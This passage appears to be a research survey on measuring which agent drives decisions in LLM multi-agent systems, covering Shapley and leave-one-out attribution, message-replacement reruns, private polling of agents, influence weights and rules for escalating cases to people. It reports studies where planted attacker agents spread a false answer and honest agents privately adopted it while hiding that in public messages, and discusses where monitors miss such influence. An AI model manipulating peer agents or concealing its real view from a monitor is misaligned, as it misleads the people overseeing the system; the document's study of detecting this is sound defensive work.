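- **The change made to the agent.** An evaluator can remove the agent, run it on a different model, rewrite its prompt or alter one of its messages.
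- **The teams compared.** An evaluator can change one agent and leave the rest of the team intact, or also test the same change in teams where other agents have changed.

Two evaluators can therefore rank the same agents differently without either making a mistake.

### Removing agents one at a time or in every combination

Leave-one-out is the simplest method. It changes or removes one agent at a time and leaves the rest as they are. If v(S) is the success rate of a team S, and N is the full team, agent i's leave-one-out score under removal is

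v(N) − v(N without i).

The Shapley value also considers smaller teams. It imagines the team assembling one agent at a time, notes how much success rises when agent i joins, and averages this rise over all possible orders:

φᵢ = Σ_S [|S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] × [v(S with i) − v(S)]

Here n is the number of agents, |S| is the size of team S, and the sum covers every team S that doesn't include agent i. The fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the members of S join before agent i.

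For example, suppose an orchestrator succeeds on 40% of tasks alone and on 70% with either or both of two redundant workers. Without the orchestrator, the system never succeeds. Leave-one-out gives the orchestrator 0.7 − 0 = 0.7. Each worker gets 0.7 − 0.7 = 0, because the other worker can do the same job. The Shapley value averages over six orders:

| Order of joining | Orchestrator adds | Worker 1 adds | Worker 2 adds |
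|---|---|---|---|
| Orchestrator, worker 1, worker 2 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0 |
| Orchestrator, worker 2, worker 1 | 0.4 | 0 | 0.3 |
| Worker 1, orchestrator, worker 2 | 0.7 | 0 | 0 |
| Worker 2, orchestrator, worker 1 | 0.7 | 0 | 0 |
| Worker 1, worker 2, orchestrator | 0.7 | 0 | 0 |
| Worker 2, worker 1, orchestrator | 0.7 | 0 | 0 |
| **Average** | **0.6** | **0.05** | **0.05** |

A designer who removed both workers because their leave-one-out scores were zero would lower the team's success rate by 30 percentage points. The Shapley values, which add up to the full team's success rate of 0.7, show that the workers do contribute.

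The orchestrator's high score shows that the system can't run without it, but not that its answer determined the decision. It would get the same score if it dropped its own answer and copied a worker's whenever one was available.

Leave-one-out scores can also understate an agent's influence. Suppose three agents are equally accurate, and the second and third to speak always adopt the first speaker's answer. If an evaluator removes the first speaker, the second takes its place and accuracy stays the same. The first speaker's leave-one-out score is therefore zero, even though that agent determined every decision.

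### Four ways to change an agent

Lu and colleagues compared several kinds of change on four sets of tasks: Minecraft planning (PlanCraft, mentioned earlier), office work such as email and scheduling (WorkBench), research questions about a fixed collection of documents (BrowseComp-Plus), and programming problems (LiveCodeBench). Teams had four or five workers with different roles, plus an orchestrator in the centralized and hybrid topologies. All the agents ran on GPT-5.4.

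The team made four kinds of change:

- Ablation removed the agent and reran the system.
- Simulated removal asked a judge model to estimate how the system would have done without the agent.
- Model replacement kept the agent's role, prompt and tools but ran it on GPT-OSS-120B, an open model.
- Prompt optimisation had an automatic optimiser rewrite the agent's instructions.

For each task set, the researchers calculated scores on 100 tasks and used 200 others to test what happened when they acted on those scores.

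In ablation tests, the orchestrator had the largest Shapley value in every centralized and hybrid system, and removing it lowered the success rate by 0.16 to 0.34. On LiveCodeBench, removing the Coder lowered the success rate by 0.62 in the independent topology and 0.64 in the decentralized one. Only the Coder had permission to edit the program, so its importance may not reflect any power to persuade the other agents.

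The systems needed an orchestrator, but replacing its model with another had far less effect, changing success by between −0.04 and +0.03. The two models may have made similar decisions, so this doesn't show whether the orchestrator's opinion mattered.

To measure how concentrated the scores were, the team used normalised entropy:

H = −(1/log n) Σᵢ pᵢ log pᵢ, where pᵢ = |φᵢ| / Σⱼ |φⱼ|

The share pᵢ is the absolute value of agent i's score divided by the sum of the absolute values of all the scores. H is 0 when one agent accounts for the whole total and 1 when all agents have equal shares. In the example above, the Shapley values of 0.6, 0.05 and 0.05 give H ≈ 0.46, while the leave-one-out scores of 0.7, 0 and 0 give H = 0.

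The table shows the entropy for centralized systems.

| Task set | Shapley, ablation | Shapley, replacement | Leave-one-out, ablation | Leave-one-out, replacement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PlanCraft | 0.580 | 0.929 | 0.534 | 0.387 |
| WorkBench | 0.739 | 0.933 | 0.794 | 0.678 |
| BrowseComp-Plus | 0.629 | 0.827 | 0.518 | 0.984 |
| LiveCodeBench | 0.481 | 0.754 | 0.524 | 0.815 |

Importance, measured by Shapley value, was more evenly spread under replacement than under ablation on all four task sets. Lu and colleagues report a broadly similar pattern for leave-one-out, but in centralized systems leave-one-out shows the reverse on PlanCraft and WorkBench. In hybrid systems, both methods show the pattern on all four task sets.

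High entropy also doesn't mean that agents share influence equally, because the formula ignores the size of the scores. When every effect is close to zero, random variation between runs can look like evenly shared importance. The median effect of replacing a model was 0.012, less than half the 0.026 for removing an agent, so the 0.929 on PlanCraft may mainly mean that no single replacement mattered much.

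The choice of replacement model also affects the result. In a separate test on PlanCraft, agents running on Llama-3.2-3B took almost no useful actions, so switching an agent to that model amounted to removing the agent.

### Can a judge model imagine the removal?

Simulated removal is much cheaper than real removal. Testing every combination of agents on PlanCraft cost an average of $264 per topology with real removal and $7 when a judge simulated it. But on individual PlanCraft tasks, the judges' estimates disagreed with the real result 30–52% of the time, mostly because the judges predicted success where the reduced team failed.

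Lu and colleagues compared the estimated and real success rates of every possible team using rank correlation and R². Rank correlation measures how well the judge orders the teams, and R² measures how close its estimates are to the real success rates. An R² of 1 is perfect, 0 is no better than always guessing the average, and a negative value is worse than that.

For centralized teams on PlanCraft, four judge models ranked the teams fairly well, with rank correlations of 0.67 to 0.80, but greatly overestimated how often they would succeed, which produced R² values between −12 and −39. For independent teams on BrowseComp-Plus, the judges ranked the teams in almost the reverse order, with rank correlations of about −0.75.

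The judges did best with independent teams on LiveCodeBench, where R² ranged from 0.79 to 0.96. Only the Coder can write a program, so a judge can predict from the role descriptions that a team without the Coder will fail.

A stronger judge was not reliably more accurate. GPT-5.4 overestimated success on PlanCraft more than GPT-5-mini did. The researchers also tried giving GPT-5-mini a scoring guide, having it criticise and revise its estimates, and taking a majority vote over three judgements. None of these consistently improved its agreement with the results of actually removing an agent.

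### When is leave-one-out good enough?

For a team of six agents, leave-one-out requires seven versions of the system, the full team and six versions that each change a different agent. Calculating exact Shapley values requires 63. In Lu and colleagues' experiments, the Shapley method used 2.2 to 11.9 times as many tokens as leave-one-out, depending on the task set and the type of change.

The two methods often ranked agents similarly, with an average correlation of 0.82 under ablation. They agreed most when the system had one agent it couldn't do without, and least on WorkBench, where two workers had identical roles for handling customers and email. The correlation under ablation there was only 0.50 in independent teams and 0.10 in decentralized teams, because leave-one-out gave most agents scores near zero.

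Leave-one-out can fail completely when agents are redundant. *Semantic Cooperative Games for Contribution Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (Jiang, Zhu and Zhu, 2026) gives the example of three agents that submit the same perfect answer, worth 14 points. Removing any one of them leaves the score at 14, so each has a leave-one-out score of zero, while the Shapley value gives each a third of the points.

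Leave-one-out was nearly as useful as the Shapley method, however, for choosing which agents to change. Lu and colleagues changed agents one after another in the order each method recommended and averaged the success rate along the way. The leave-one-out order scored 0.004 lower than the Shapley order, a small difference given a typical score of 0.38.

The type of change made more difference. When the team could optimise only one agent's prompt, choosing the agent by the effect of removing it led to 44.2% success, while choosing it by the leave-one-out effect of prompt optimisation led to 48.0%. An essential agent may have little room for improvement. The LiveCodeBench Coder, for instance, gained only 0.02 to 0.03 from a better prompt.

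### The ranking can change with the outcome

Lu and colleagues also audited MDTeamGPT, a medical system built by another team. A primary care agent assigns each case to specialist agents, which discuss it for up to six rounds. A lead physician organises their views, a safety reviewer checks the result, and another reviewer stores the reasoning for later cases.

The auditors replaced the model behind one agent at a time, switching from GPT-5-mini to the 27-billion-parameter version of Qwen 3.5. They measured how each replacement affected diagnostic accuracy and answers to questions about medical ethics. When they ranked the agents by their effect on each measure, the order for accuracy was almost the reverse of the order for ethics.

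Replacing the specialist's model slightly lowered accuracy but raised the ethics score by 0.06, the largest gain. Replacing the safety reviewer's model lowered accuracy by 0.01 and the ethics score by 0.08. Replacing the models behind the specialist, the primary care agent and the reasoning reviewer together raised the ethics score by four percentage points without reducing accuracy. Removing three agents lowered the ethics score by 4.6 points.

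The accuracy figures come from only 100 questions, so a change of 0.01 is one question and the exact ranking is uncertain. But the audit illustrates why a single accuracy score can't show which agent shapes a system's ethical judgements. A test of whether one agent's view dominates should measure which answer the system adopts, whether or not that answer is correct.

### Keep the agent and change its view

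An evaluator can test directly for capture of the view in five steps:

1. Record the opening answers of all the agents.
2. Replace one agent's opening message with a message that supports answer A, and in a second version with one that supports answer B. The two messages should have similar length, tone and stated confidence, because these can also affect how persuasive they are.
3. Let all the agents continue normally from that point.
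4. Run each version several times, because language models can respond differently to the same input.
5. Repeat the test for every other agent.

The agent's effect on the decision is

E = P(decision is A | agent opens with A) − P(decision is A | agent opens with B).

E is 1 if the decision always follows the agent's opening answer and 0 if the opening answer makes no difference. We subtract the second probability because the system might choose A most of the time regardless of the agent's opening answer.

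Suppose the evaluator tests the triage agent on one chest-pain case, with 20 runs of each version. The panel decides "reflux" in 16 runs when the triage agent opens with "reflux" and in 4 when it opens with "heart", so E is 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6. When the evaluator varies the cardiology agent's opening in the same way, the panel decides "reflux" in 11 and 9 runs respectively, so E is 0.55 − 0.45 = 0.1.

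With so few runs, the 95% margins of error are about 0.25 for the triage agent and 0.31 for the cardiology agent. The triage agent's effect is clear, while the cardiology agent's could be zero. With 100 runs of each version, the triage agent's margin would shrink to about 0.11.

One case can't show a lasting pattern, so the evaluator should average E over many cases. In the independent three-agent vote described at the start, each agent's average effect is 0.32. An average of 0.6 for one agent and 0.1 for the others would point to capture, unless the dominant agent's accuracy justifies its influence.

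The planted message can distort the result. If the triage agent thinks the patient has a heart problem, it may abandon the planted "reflux" in the next round, which would make it look less influential than it usually is. Telling it to defend "reflux" would solve this but could make it more stubborn than usual. The evaluator could instead generate the agent's opening answer many times and use messages in which it reached each answer on its own. This works only if the agent's answer varies between runs.

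An orchestrator needs a different version of the test because it may never state an opening answer. To test the effect of its framing, the evaluator can change one word in the orchestrator's message to the workers, such as "whether" to "how", and see if the final recommendation changes. To test whether the orchestrator uses the workers' reports, the evaluator can change those reports and leave the orchestrator unchanged.

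### Published versions of this test

The message-replacement method in *The Trace Is the State* comes closest to testing which agent drove a decision, but it scores each alternative message by the team's reward. In mathematics, that reward depends on whether the solution is correct, so two messages that lead to different wrong answers get the same score. To detect capture, an evaluator could instead score a run 1 if the final decision matches the answer in the replaced message and 0 if it doesn't.

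Other experiments change a message or a view but measure something narrower than the final decision. Batra and colleagues measured only how far one reader's preferences moved. Abedini and colleagues counted how often other agents switched to a wrong answer that an attacker had been instructed to keep defending. Zhang and colleagues hid a message from the next agent to measure laziness, but this doesn't test what a different claim would have done.

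*Key Decision-Makers in Multi-Agent Debates* (2025) examines how many agents it takes to reverse a debate's outcome when either the correct or the incorrect agents come first. This tests the effects of the number and order of agents more than the effect of any one agent's view.

An evaluator can also change an agent's tone. Qian (2026), in *What Does Multi-Agent Debate Actually Change?*, had groups of two or three models discuss 50 political and social questions. The groups used recent models, including three versions of GPT-5.6. At each turn, Qian instructed the speaker to seek common ground, stay neutral or challenge the other's position.

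The instruction strongly affected how much agreement the models expressed. They reported strong agreement in 71–96% of friendly replies, depending on the group, but in only 10–19% of hostile ones. Yet a model's last answer matched its first 92–97% of the time. Some models may have agreed from the start and had nothing to change, but the results show why an evaluator should count changed decisions rather than expressions of agreement.

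Qian also examined two open models' probabilities after a partner challenged their view. The probability of the answer they already held barely changed, rising by 3.0 percentage points for Qwen3.8-27B and falling by 1.3 for the other model. But in 46 of 55 cases, Qwen3.8-27B's most likely rating of the reasons it had given earlier dropped from "completely agree" to "mostly agree".

Jiang and colleagues inserted errors into one agent's work and measured how much the system's score fell. In one workflow, several specialists worked in parallel and a final agent merged and formatted their results. The final agent added almost no content, but corrupting its output lowered the score sharply. This shows how much damage an agent can do from its position, but not that its own view prevails in normal use, since an agent that faithfully passes on the specialists' conclusions could do the same damage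 if someone corrupted its output.

### Restarting a recorded run

*The Trace Is the State* objects to ablation because removing an agent changes what the later agents read. If the triage agent always sends a diagnosis, the cardiology agent normally never sees a blank in its place. When an evaluator removes the triage agent, the panel may do worse either because the diagnosis was useful or because the cardiology agent handles the blank badly.

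The paper proves a limit on this distortion. Let V be the team's expected reward given what a later agent reads. The distortion is at most the range of V (its highest value minus its lowest) multiplied by how much the removal changes what the agent reads, on a scale from 0 to 1. For example, suppose V can range from 0.3 to 0.9 and the removal leaves an empty message, which the later agent never normally reads. The change then counts as 1, so the distortion could be as large as 0.6.

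More runs don't reduce this error. It is the same for every alternative message at a given point in the discussion, so it doesn't affect which message looks best. But it can differ between agents, so ranking them by what happens when they are removed is risky. The error matters less to a designer deciding whether to delete an agent, because the later agents would face the same gap in real use after the deletion.

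Instead of leaving a gap, the method has the same agent write several alternative messages and lets the team finish several times from each. A message's credit is its average reward minus the average reward of the other alternatives:

credit of message j = Q̂ⱼ − b₋ⱼ

Here Q̂ⱼ is the average reward after message j, and b₋ⱼ is the average reward after the other alternative messages. Every alternative starts from the same history, so you only have to rerun the part that comes after the message.

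This works only if the record contains everything that affects what happens next. According to the paper, if the record includes all messages, tool results, stored notes and decisions about who speaks next, the evaluator can restore them exactly. If some part of the process is random, the evaluator can generate it again, but this adds noise. If something outside the record matters, such as a customer's reaction to an email an agent has already sent, the paper offers no guarantee.

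The estimates can be noisy even when these conditions hold. With n alternatives and B runs shared equally between them, the variance of a message's credit is

σ²n² / [B(n − 1)],

where σ² is the variance in reward between runs that start from the same message. Suppose a team succeeds half the time, so σ² = 0.25. With four alternatives and four runs each, the variance is 0.25 × 16/(16 × 3) ≈ 0.083, which corresponds to a typical error of 0.29 on a scale where success is 1. An evaluator may therefore need many runs to tell two similar messages apart.

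In experiments on six workflows with two to ten decision points, the observed noise was 0.90 to 1.07 times this prediction. The paper also compared the ranking of credits from four runs per alternative with a reference ranking based on 16 runs. Their correlation was 0.69, close to the 0.73 between two separate 16-run references. A model trained to predict the credits without rerunning anything reached only 0.29. That comparison used a team of two small agents, so it doesn't establish how well the method ranks messages in a large debate.

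### Reading the record without rerunning

Jiang and colleagues try to assign credit from one recorded run without restarting it. A language model breaks the record into statements and labels each one as new, carried over from an earlier message or derived from earlier statements. It then traces each part of the final answer that earns points back to the agents whose statements support it.

In one of the paper's examples, agent A extracts a patient's symptoms, agent B infers a heart attack from them, and agent C reaches the same diagnosis directly from the notes. The diagnosis is worth 10 points and has two sufficient sources:

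(A and B) or C

The method applies the Shapley value to this rule. A and B both join before C in a third of all orders. C earns the points in the other two thirds, so its share is 6.7 points. A earns them only in the order B, A, C, and B only in the order A, B, C, so each gets 1.7 points. No team has to run again, because the rule determines which teams could have produced the diagnosis.

If one source contains another, the method drops the longer one. For instance, "B alone, or A and B together" becomes "B alone", and A gets no credit. This prevents an agent from getting credit for repeating or padding what another agent already supplied.

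The result equals the ordinary Shapley value only if success depends on which agents take part and not on the order in which they speak, all relevant information is visible in the record, and no message cancels or hides another. Debates often break these conditions, since agents influence one another and speaking order can matter.

The main accuracy test was designed to meet the conditions. Three agents worked separately on parts of 50 medical questions, and the system combined their answers. The researchers calculated exact Shapley values by scoring all seven possible teams of agents, then compared each method's ranking of the agents with the exact ranking using Kendall's correlation, where 1 means identical order. The new method scored 0.81, leave-one-out scored 0.58, and a judge that estimated the shares directly scored 0.48. The new method needed one-seventh as many model calls as the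 exact calculation. The researchers excluded criteria that the scoring model scored inconsistently, so accuracy could be lower in ordinary use.

Jiang and colleagues also checked whether the traced links were real by removing the statements that supposedly supported a later statement and having the same agent write its message again. This confirmed the link in 149 of 160 cases. On average, the later statement appeared in 96% of reruns with the original text and in 2% of reruns with the supporting statements removed. Rewording the text without removing the support made no difference. The test can confirm reported links, but it doesn't measure how many links the method missed.

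Different language models produced very different maps of the same run. For some pairs of models, only about 6% of the links matched. The agent rankings based on these maps were more stable, with average correlations of 0.82 to 0.96 to the reference model's rankings.

In four more complex workflows, the scores had an average rank correlation of 0.87 with the damage from inserting moderate or severe errors, and 0.81 with the damage from removing agents. Each correlation compares only five agents, one of which only passed text along, so a change in one agent's rank could alter it considerably. In the medical workflow, the agent that wrote the next steps and safety limits received 22% of the credit, but removing it accounted for 78% of the total loss.

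These workflows also gave agents separate responsibilities and limited what later agents could reconstruct, which makes sources easier to trace. In the chest-pain panel, however, all three agents read the same notes. If the cardiology agent writes "reflux" and lists symptoms, it may have copied the triage agent or reached the diagnosis independently. Batra and colleagues' results suggest that the text may not show which happened, because an agent can settle on a peer's answer before it writes any reasons of its own. Replacing the triage agent's message with "heart" and rerunning the panel directly tests whether the cardiology agent is following the triage agent.

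## What should a running system monitor?

Changing an agent's message and rerunning the system is the most direct way to test which agent drove a decision, but it is too expensive for everyday use. Testing all three members of the medical panel on a single case takes 120 runs, at 20 runs for each of two versions per agent. A running system can instead keep cheaper records of every decision and use them to pick the cases worth rerunning. The following procedure combines methods from separate studies:

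1. Record each agent's opening answer privately, before it reads any other agent.
2. Record every change of answer and which agent held the new answer first.
3. Estimate influence weights separately for each type of task.
4. Track how concentrated those weights are over time.
5. Rerun a sample of cases with changed messages.
6. Send suspicious cases to a person.

Researchers have tested private recording, fitted influence weights, reruns and rules for involving a person, but in separate experiments on research tasks. None of these experiments tested the whole procedure. Tracing each change to the agent that first held the new answer is still a proposal, as is tracking influence weights over months of use. Lu and colleagues audited a complete medical system, MDTeamGPT, but it was a research design run on test questions.

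### Asking each agent privately

An agent's messages don't reliably show what it would answer in private. *Believed but Not Said* (Huang, Zou and colleagues, 2026) measured the difference in groups of ten agents that discussed a factual question for 16 rounds. In some groups, one or three of the agents were attackers instructed to argue for the same false answer. After each round, the researchers asked every honest agent the question in a separate call and kept the reply out of the discussion. A judge model labelled these private answers and marked whether each public message supported the false answer.

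The study used six models and 143 questions, selected so that models almost never gave the false answer unprompted. Without an attacker, 0.6% of honest agents privately gave the false answer at the end. One attacker raised this to 44.8%, and three raised it to 60.5%.

With three attackers, honest agents privately gave the false answer in 51.6% of the turns that followed an attacker's message, but publicly supported it in only 19.7%. When an agent's private answer was false, it publicly ignored the false claim 37% of the time, supported it 34%, hedged 21% and rejected it 7%. A monitor that reads only the discussion would miss about two-thirds of these cases. The judge may have overlooked some implied support, which would make the gap look larger than it is.

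When the researchers asked agents for their own view, the agents kept 86% of their false answers, so the private answers were more than summaries of the discussion.

Qian found the opposite mismatch, in which agents' expressed agreement varied widely while their answers stayed the same. The study measured each debate in five ways:

- how much agreement the speaker reported
- how much agreement an outside judge saw in the text
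- whether the speaker's answer changed at that turn
- how far the probabilities behind the answer moved
- whether the agent's last answer differed from its first

The judge's ratings matched the speakers' own in 82–92% of replies. But in debates between two agents, answers changed in only 4–5% of turns. When Qian also secretly told one agent to oppose its partner, the partner leaned towards disagreement in 76% of its replies, up from 26%, but changed its answer in only 7.7%, up from 6.4%.

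Agents changed their minds far more often in Huang and colleagues' study than in Qian's, perhaps because Huang's attackers repeated a factual claim for 16 rounds, while Qian's agents exchanged a few messages about political and social opinions. A monitor's baseline for how often agents change their minds should therefore come from the system's own records.

In both studies, an open concession was a warning sign. When Qian's agents strongly agreed with a partner who had just disagreed with them, they changed their answers in 55–100% of cases, depending on the group, though each group had at most 20 such cases. Huang and colleagues looked at agents that held the true answer and spoke first in a round. Of those that supported the false claim, 27.8% privately gave the false answer after the round, compared with 1.8% of those that corrected the claim.

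Asking for an answer can also influence the agent. In Qian's debates, the average probability that Qwen3.8-27B gave to its chosen option was 46% before it stated an answer and 93% afterwards. The monitor should therefore keep its questions and the replies out of the agent's later prompts, as Huang and colleagues did.

Asking each agent one private question per round roughly doubles the number of model calls. Asking only at the start, after each of the first few rounds and at the end would take fewer calls. In Huang and colleagues' groups, about 80% of the eventual spread had happened by the fourth round.

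### Tracing each change to its source

Suppose the triage agent opens with "reflux" and the gastroenterology and cardiology agents open with "heart". The gastroenterology agent switches to "reflux" in the first round, and the cardiology agent switches in the second. Two agents already held "reflux" by then, so the log doesn't show which of them persuaded the cardiology agent. But the gastroenterology agent got the view from the triage agent, so the log should also record the triage agent as the original holder.

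A system that records only the latest source of an answer would miss much of one agent's influence. In Huang and colleagues' groups with three attackers, the attackers started the spread of a false answer, and the agents they had persuaded continued it. An honest agent had a 9% chance of adopting the false answer in a given round if no other honest agent had adopted it yet, and a 66% chance once five or more had.

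The agent that first held the winning view may also differ from the most forceful agent. Minegishi and colleagues attribute the strongest model's success in their label game to its tendency to amplify whatever view is most common in its context. A model like this could help another agent's view win.

Hao and colleagues found that agents also change some answers just by reconsidering them. The monitor should use a reflection control to estimate how often this happens, then subtract that rate before attributing changes to other agents' influence.

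### A worked log

In an invented log from a four-agent system, 200 tasks began with three agents giving the same answer and one giving a different answer. Agent A gave the different answer on 50 of these tasks, and one of the other three agents gave it on the remaining 150.

| Who opened alone | Tasks | Lone view prevailed | Lone view was right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A | 50 | 35 (70%) | 20 (40%) |
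| Any other agent | 150 | 30 (20%) | 60 (40%) |

When A alone held a view, it was right as often as the other agents were when they alone held one, but its view prevailed 3.5 times as often. A was right 20 times, so at least 15 of its 35 views that prevailed were wrong.

If each task has two possible answers, the other three agents were right on the 30 tasks where A was wrong. Following them every time would have produced 30 correct decisions out of 50. If A prevailed 70% of the time whether it was right or wrong, the system made only 23 correct decisions, 14 in which A was right and prevailed and 9 in which A was wrong and lost. By this comparison, A's influence is unearned, because the system made seven fewer correct decisions than it would have by following the other three.

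Chance is unlikely to explain A's greater influence, because the gap between 70% and 20% has a 95% margin of error of about 14 percentage points. A's accuracy is less certain. An agent that is right half the time would score 20 or fewer out of 50 about one time in ten, and if A's true accuracy were above 50%, the system would do best to follow it. With 200 lone views and the same 40% accuracy, the margin of error on A's accuracy would be about seven points, which would rule out a true accuracy of 50% or more. If many tasks are near-copies of each other, the real margins are wider.

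The mix of tasks could reverse the conclusion. Suppose the tasks have more than two possible answers and A's 50 lone views break down like this:

| Task type | Tasks | A right | Other three right | A prevailed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard | 35 | 17 | 9 | 32 |
| Easy | 15 | 3 | 12 | 3 |
| Total | 50 | 20 | 21 | 35 |

The totals for A are the same as before, but A now prevails mainly on hard tasks, where it is right almost twice as often as the other three, and usually gives way on easy ones. Its accuracy on the hard tasks justifies its influence, although the combined figures make that influence look unearned. The monitor should therefore make this comparison within each task type, using types the designer chose before seeing the results.

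### Estimating weights and their concentration

The log above uses only tasks on which one agent disagreed with all the others. A statistical model can use every recorded answer. *From Process Loss to Assembly Bonus* (2026) fitted one to group discussions in which agents had to select cards. In simplified form, it predicts whether agent i selects a card in round t from three earlier records:

cᵢ(t) = a + b₁cᵢ(t−1) + b₂p(t−1) + b₃cᵢ(0)

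Here c is 1 if the agent selects the card and 0 if it doesn't, p is the average choice of its peers, and cᵢ(0) is its private opening choice. The constants a, b₁, b₂ and b₃ are fitted. Language models followed their peers more closely than people did, but the opening choice still had some influence in both.

The term b₂ measures how strongly an agent follows its peers on average, so it can't show which peer is dominant. A monitor could instead use a separate term for each peer. In a group of five, each agent has four peers, which makes 20 terms. Estimating that many takes more data, which is one reason to combine many tasks of the same type.

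Combining all types would hide the differences between questions that Bause and colleagues found. The evaluator should also test the fit on discussions the model has not seen, because *Opinion dynamics and mutual influence with LLM agents through dialog simulation* found that such equations described Mistral Large poorly.

The evaluator can then summarise the influence weights w as an effective number of influential agents:

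N_eff = 1 / Σⱼ wⱼ²

N_eff is 3 when three agents have equal influence and 1 when one agent has all of it. The medical panel's weights of 0.84, 0.08 and 0.08 give an N_eff of 1.4, as calculated earlier.

A low effective number on one task may only mean that the group followed an expert. Suppose each of the three agents has a weight of 0.84 on a different third of the tasks. The effective number is 1.4 on every task, but each agent's average weight is one third, which gives an effective number of 3. If the same agent had the 0.84 weight on every task, both figures would be 1.4. The monitor should therefore calculate the effective number from average weights as well as for each task, and record which agent leads.

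Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Social Networks of LLM Agents*, use the same formula to study agents that read only some of their peers. Their system ranks each agent's sources by how much the agent has heard from them and how central they are in the network, then includes only the highest-ranked sources in the agent's prompt. They prove that if every agent's attention is narrow enough and centres on one dominant agent, the effective number is at most eight, however large the group.

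In one experiment, 24 agents had to pool their clues, with a confident agent that had a wrong answer at the centre of the network. Selecting from a wider range of sources raised accuracy by 64 percentage points. Narrow selection did not cause the same collapse in accuracy when the wrong agent was absent.

Liu and colleagues also tested an automatic correction that lowers an agent's ranking when its messages take up more than an equal share of the others' prompts. It raised accuracy from 10% to 61% over the discussion. In Werewolf, a game in which agents try to identify a hidden opponent, accuracy rose only from 5% to 18%. The correction equalises influence regardless of competence, so it could also reduce the influence of a real expert.

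These weights come from message records, not from observed changes in answers. In a separate test on numerical estimates, they explained 74% of the variation in the groups' results, so message records may provide a useful first estimate.

*The Ringelmann Effect in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) calculates an effective team size from the spread of final answers. This size is 1 whenever a team is unanimous, so it doesn't show whether one agent persuaded the rest or all of them reached the answer independently.

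### Choosing what to rerun

The monitor should rerun tasks where the group settled on a view that only one agent held at the start (this would be 65 of the 200 tasks in the invented log). It should also rerun a random sample, since some forms of capture don't show up in the log.

A simple rerun removes all peer messages to see how much communication matters. Liu (2026), in *BOUNDARY_SYNC*, tested a measure of this kind with five GPT-4o agents. The agents had contrasting personas and judged gender stereotypes over ten rounds by dividing probability among five categories. During part of the discussion, each agent's prompt included its own previous answer, the average of its peers' answers and an instruction on how to weight them. The study calculated

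coupling factor = average shift with communication / average shift in isolation.

The shift is the divergence between an agent's new answer and the answer it carried over from the previous round, which includes any blending with its peers' answers. A factor below 1 means that communication kept agents closer to the blended answer. Over 30 repetitions, the factor was 0.80 with peers' answers, 0.98 without them and 1.08 when irrelevant text replaced them, so adding text to the prompt was not enough to produce the effect.

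However, the prompt also repeated the agent's own answer, which could have made the agent more consistent without any social influence. Groups of three had a factor of 1.14, but the study gives no margin of error.

In another version, peers' answers appeared only in some rounds. The average shift was 0.046 in rounds with peers' answers and 0.116 in rounds without them, with no lasting build-up. This suggests that an evaluator can remove peer messages from the prompt and see whether an agent returns to its own view. The coupling factor measures how much agents respond to the group, but finding which agent leads it still requires changing one agent's message at a time.

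### When a person should decide

Even a consensus that no agent captured can be wrong, so the system needs a rule for when not to act on one. Wang, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *From Debate to Decision*, tested such a rule with three models from different developers, which debated multiple-choice questions over four rounds. The rule works as follows:

1. Each agent gives a probability for every option, and the system averages them.
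2. On a separate set of questions with known answers, the designer finds a cut-off that the correct option's average probability reaches about 95% of the time.
3. On each new question, the system keeps every option that reaches the cut-off.
4. If one option remains, the system acts on it. If several remain, it sends them to a person, and if none do, it asks for a full review.

This is a form of conformal prediction. If the new questions come from the same source as the calibration questions, the kept options include the correct one at least 95% of the time on average. The guarantee applies to a round the designer fixes in advance, not to a system that stops as soon as one option remains. It also doesn't mean a single remaining option is right 95% of the time.

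The team tested the rule on 4,158 MMLU-Pro questions. After the last round, the agents all agreed on a wrong answer for 586 questions and on the right answer for 3,434. The table compares the rule with two simpler ones. The figures for the last rule in the table follow from the study's counts of initial disagreements.

| Send to a person if | Wrong consensus flagged (%) | Right consensus flagged (%) |
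|---|---|---|
| The conformal rule keeps several options | 81.9 | 31.9 |
| The top option's average probability is below 95% | 79.4 | 26.8 |
| The agents' opening answers differed | 80.0 | 39–44 |

All three rules catch about four-fifths of the wrong decisions. The conformal rule adds a guarantee and a list of plausible options for the reviewer, but the fixed 95% threshold raises fewer false alarms. Comparing opening answers needs no probabilities or calibration questions, although it sends more correct decisions for review.

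The conformal rule still leaves people a lot to review, since it would send them about 480 wrong decisions and 1,095 right ones from these unanimous cases. The rule's value also depends on the subject. In law, it kept any option with an average probability of at least 0.3%, and flagged 97.5% of wrong consensuses and 95.9% of right ones. In mathematics, where the cut-off was 26%, it flagged only 11.4% of wrong consensuses.

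Wang and colleagues did not test human reviewers, so the figures measure how many errors reach a person, not how many that person would correct. None of the three rules identifies which agent caused a consensus. To work that out, the reviewer also needs the agents' opening answers and the record of changes, particularly when a view that only one agent held at first has become unanimous.

### What the records can miss

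How much an agent says is a poor measure of its influence. Huang and colleagues compared one attacker in a group of ten, where it wrote a tenth of the messages, with one attacker paired with a single honest agent, where it wrote half. In the group, 39.3% of honest agents ended with the false answer, compared with 45.6% in the pair, a difference that could be due to chance.

Counts of activity can mislead. *Do Agent Societies Develop Intellectual Elites?* (2026) reports that the effective number of agents contributing to the reasoning fell from 88% of the group in groups of eight to 64% in groups of 512. This figure measures how agents shared the work, not whose view prevailed.

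Batra and colleagues found that an agent has often settled on its new answer before it starts writing its explanation, so its written reasons are also unreliable evidence of why it changed. Operators should count answer changes in the log and treat the reasons as clues about what to test.

The way a planner words a question can keep its workers from disagreeing. If it asks them how to cut the support budget, all their first answers may assume the budget should be cut. The log then contains no disagreement to count, and the workers' influence weights may look balanced, even though the planner has ruled out the option of not cutting. To detect this, the monitor can privately give some workers the manager's original question and compare their answers with the answers to the planner's version.

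Measures based on a model's attention can miss influence too. Blocking attention to one agent's message, as Zhang and colleagues did, doesn't remove ideas that another agent has already repeated. Some newer models also have recurrent layers, which carry a running summary of earlier text that blocking only the attention layers would leave intact. Replacing the message and rerunning everything after it avoids both problems, and works with commercial models whose internals an outside evaluator can't see.

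A monitor that runs on the same model as the agents may share their bias. If the model tends to overrate a certain kind of argument, the monitor may not flag a decision based on one. Studies by Qian and by Huang and colleagues both used judges from model families that took no part in the discussions, but neither measured how much worse a judge from the same family would have been. A different model can have its own biases, so people should check some of its labels. In Qian's study, a person reviewed the judge's ratings of 50 replies and agreed with 43.
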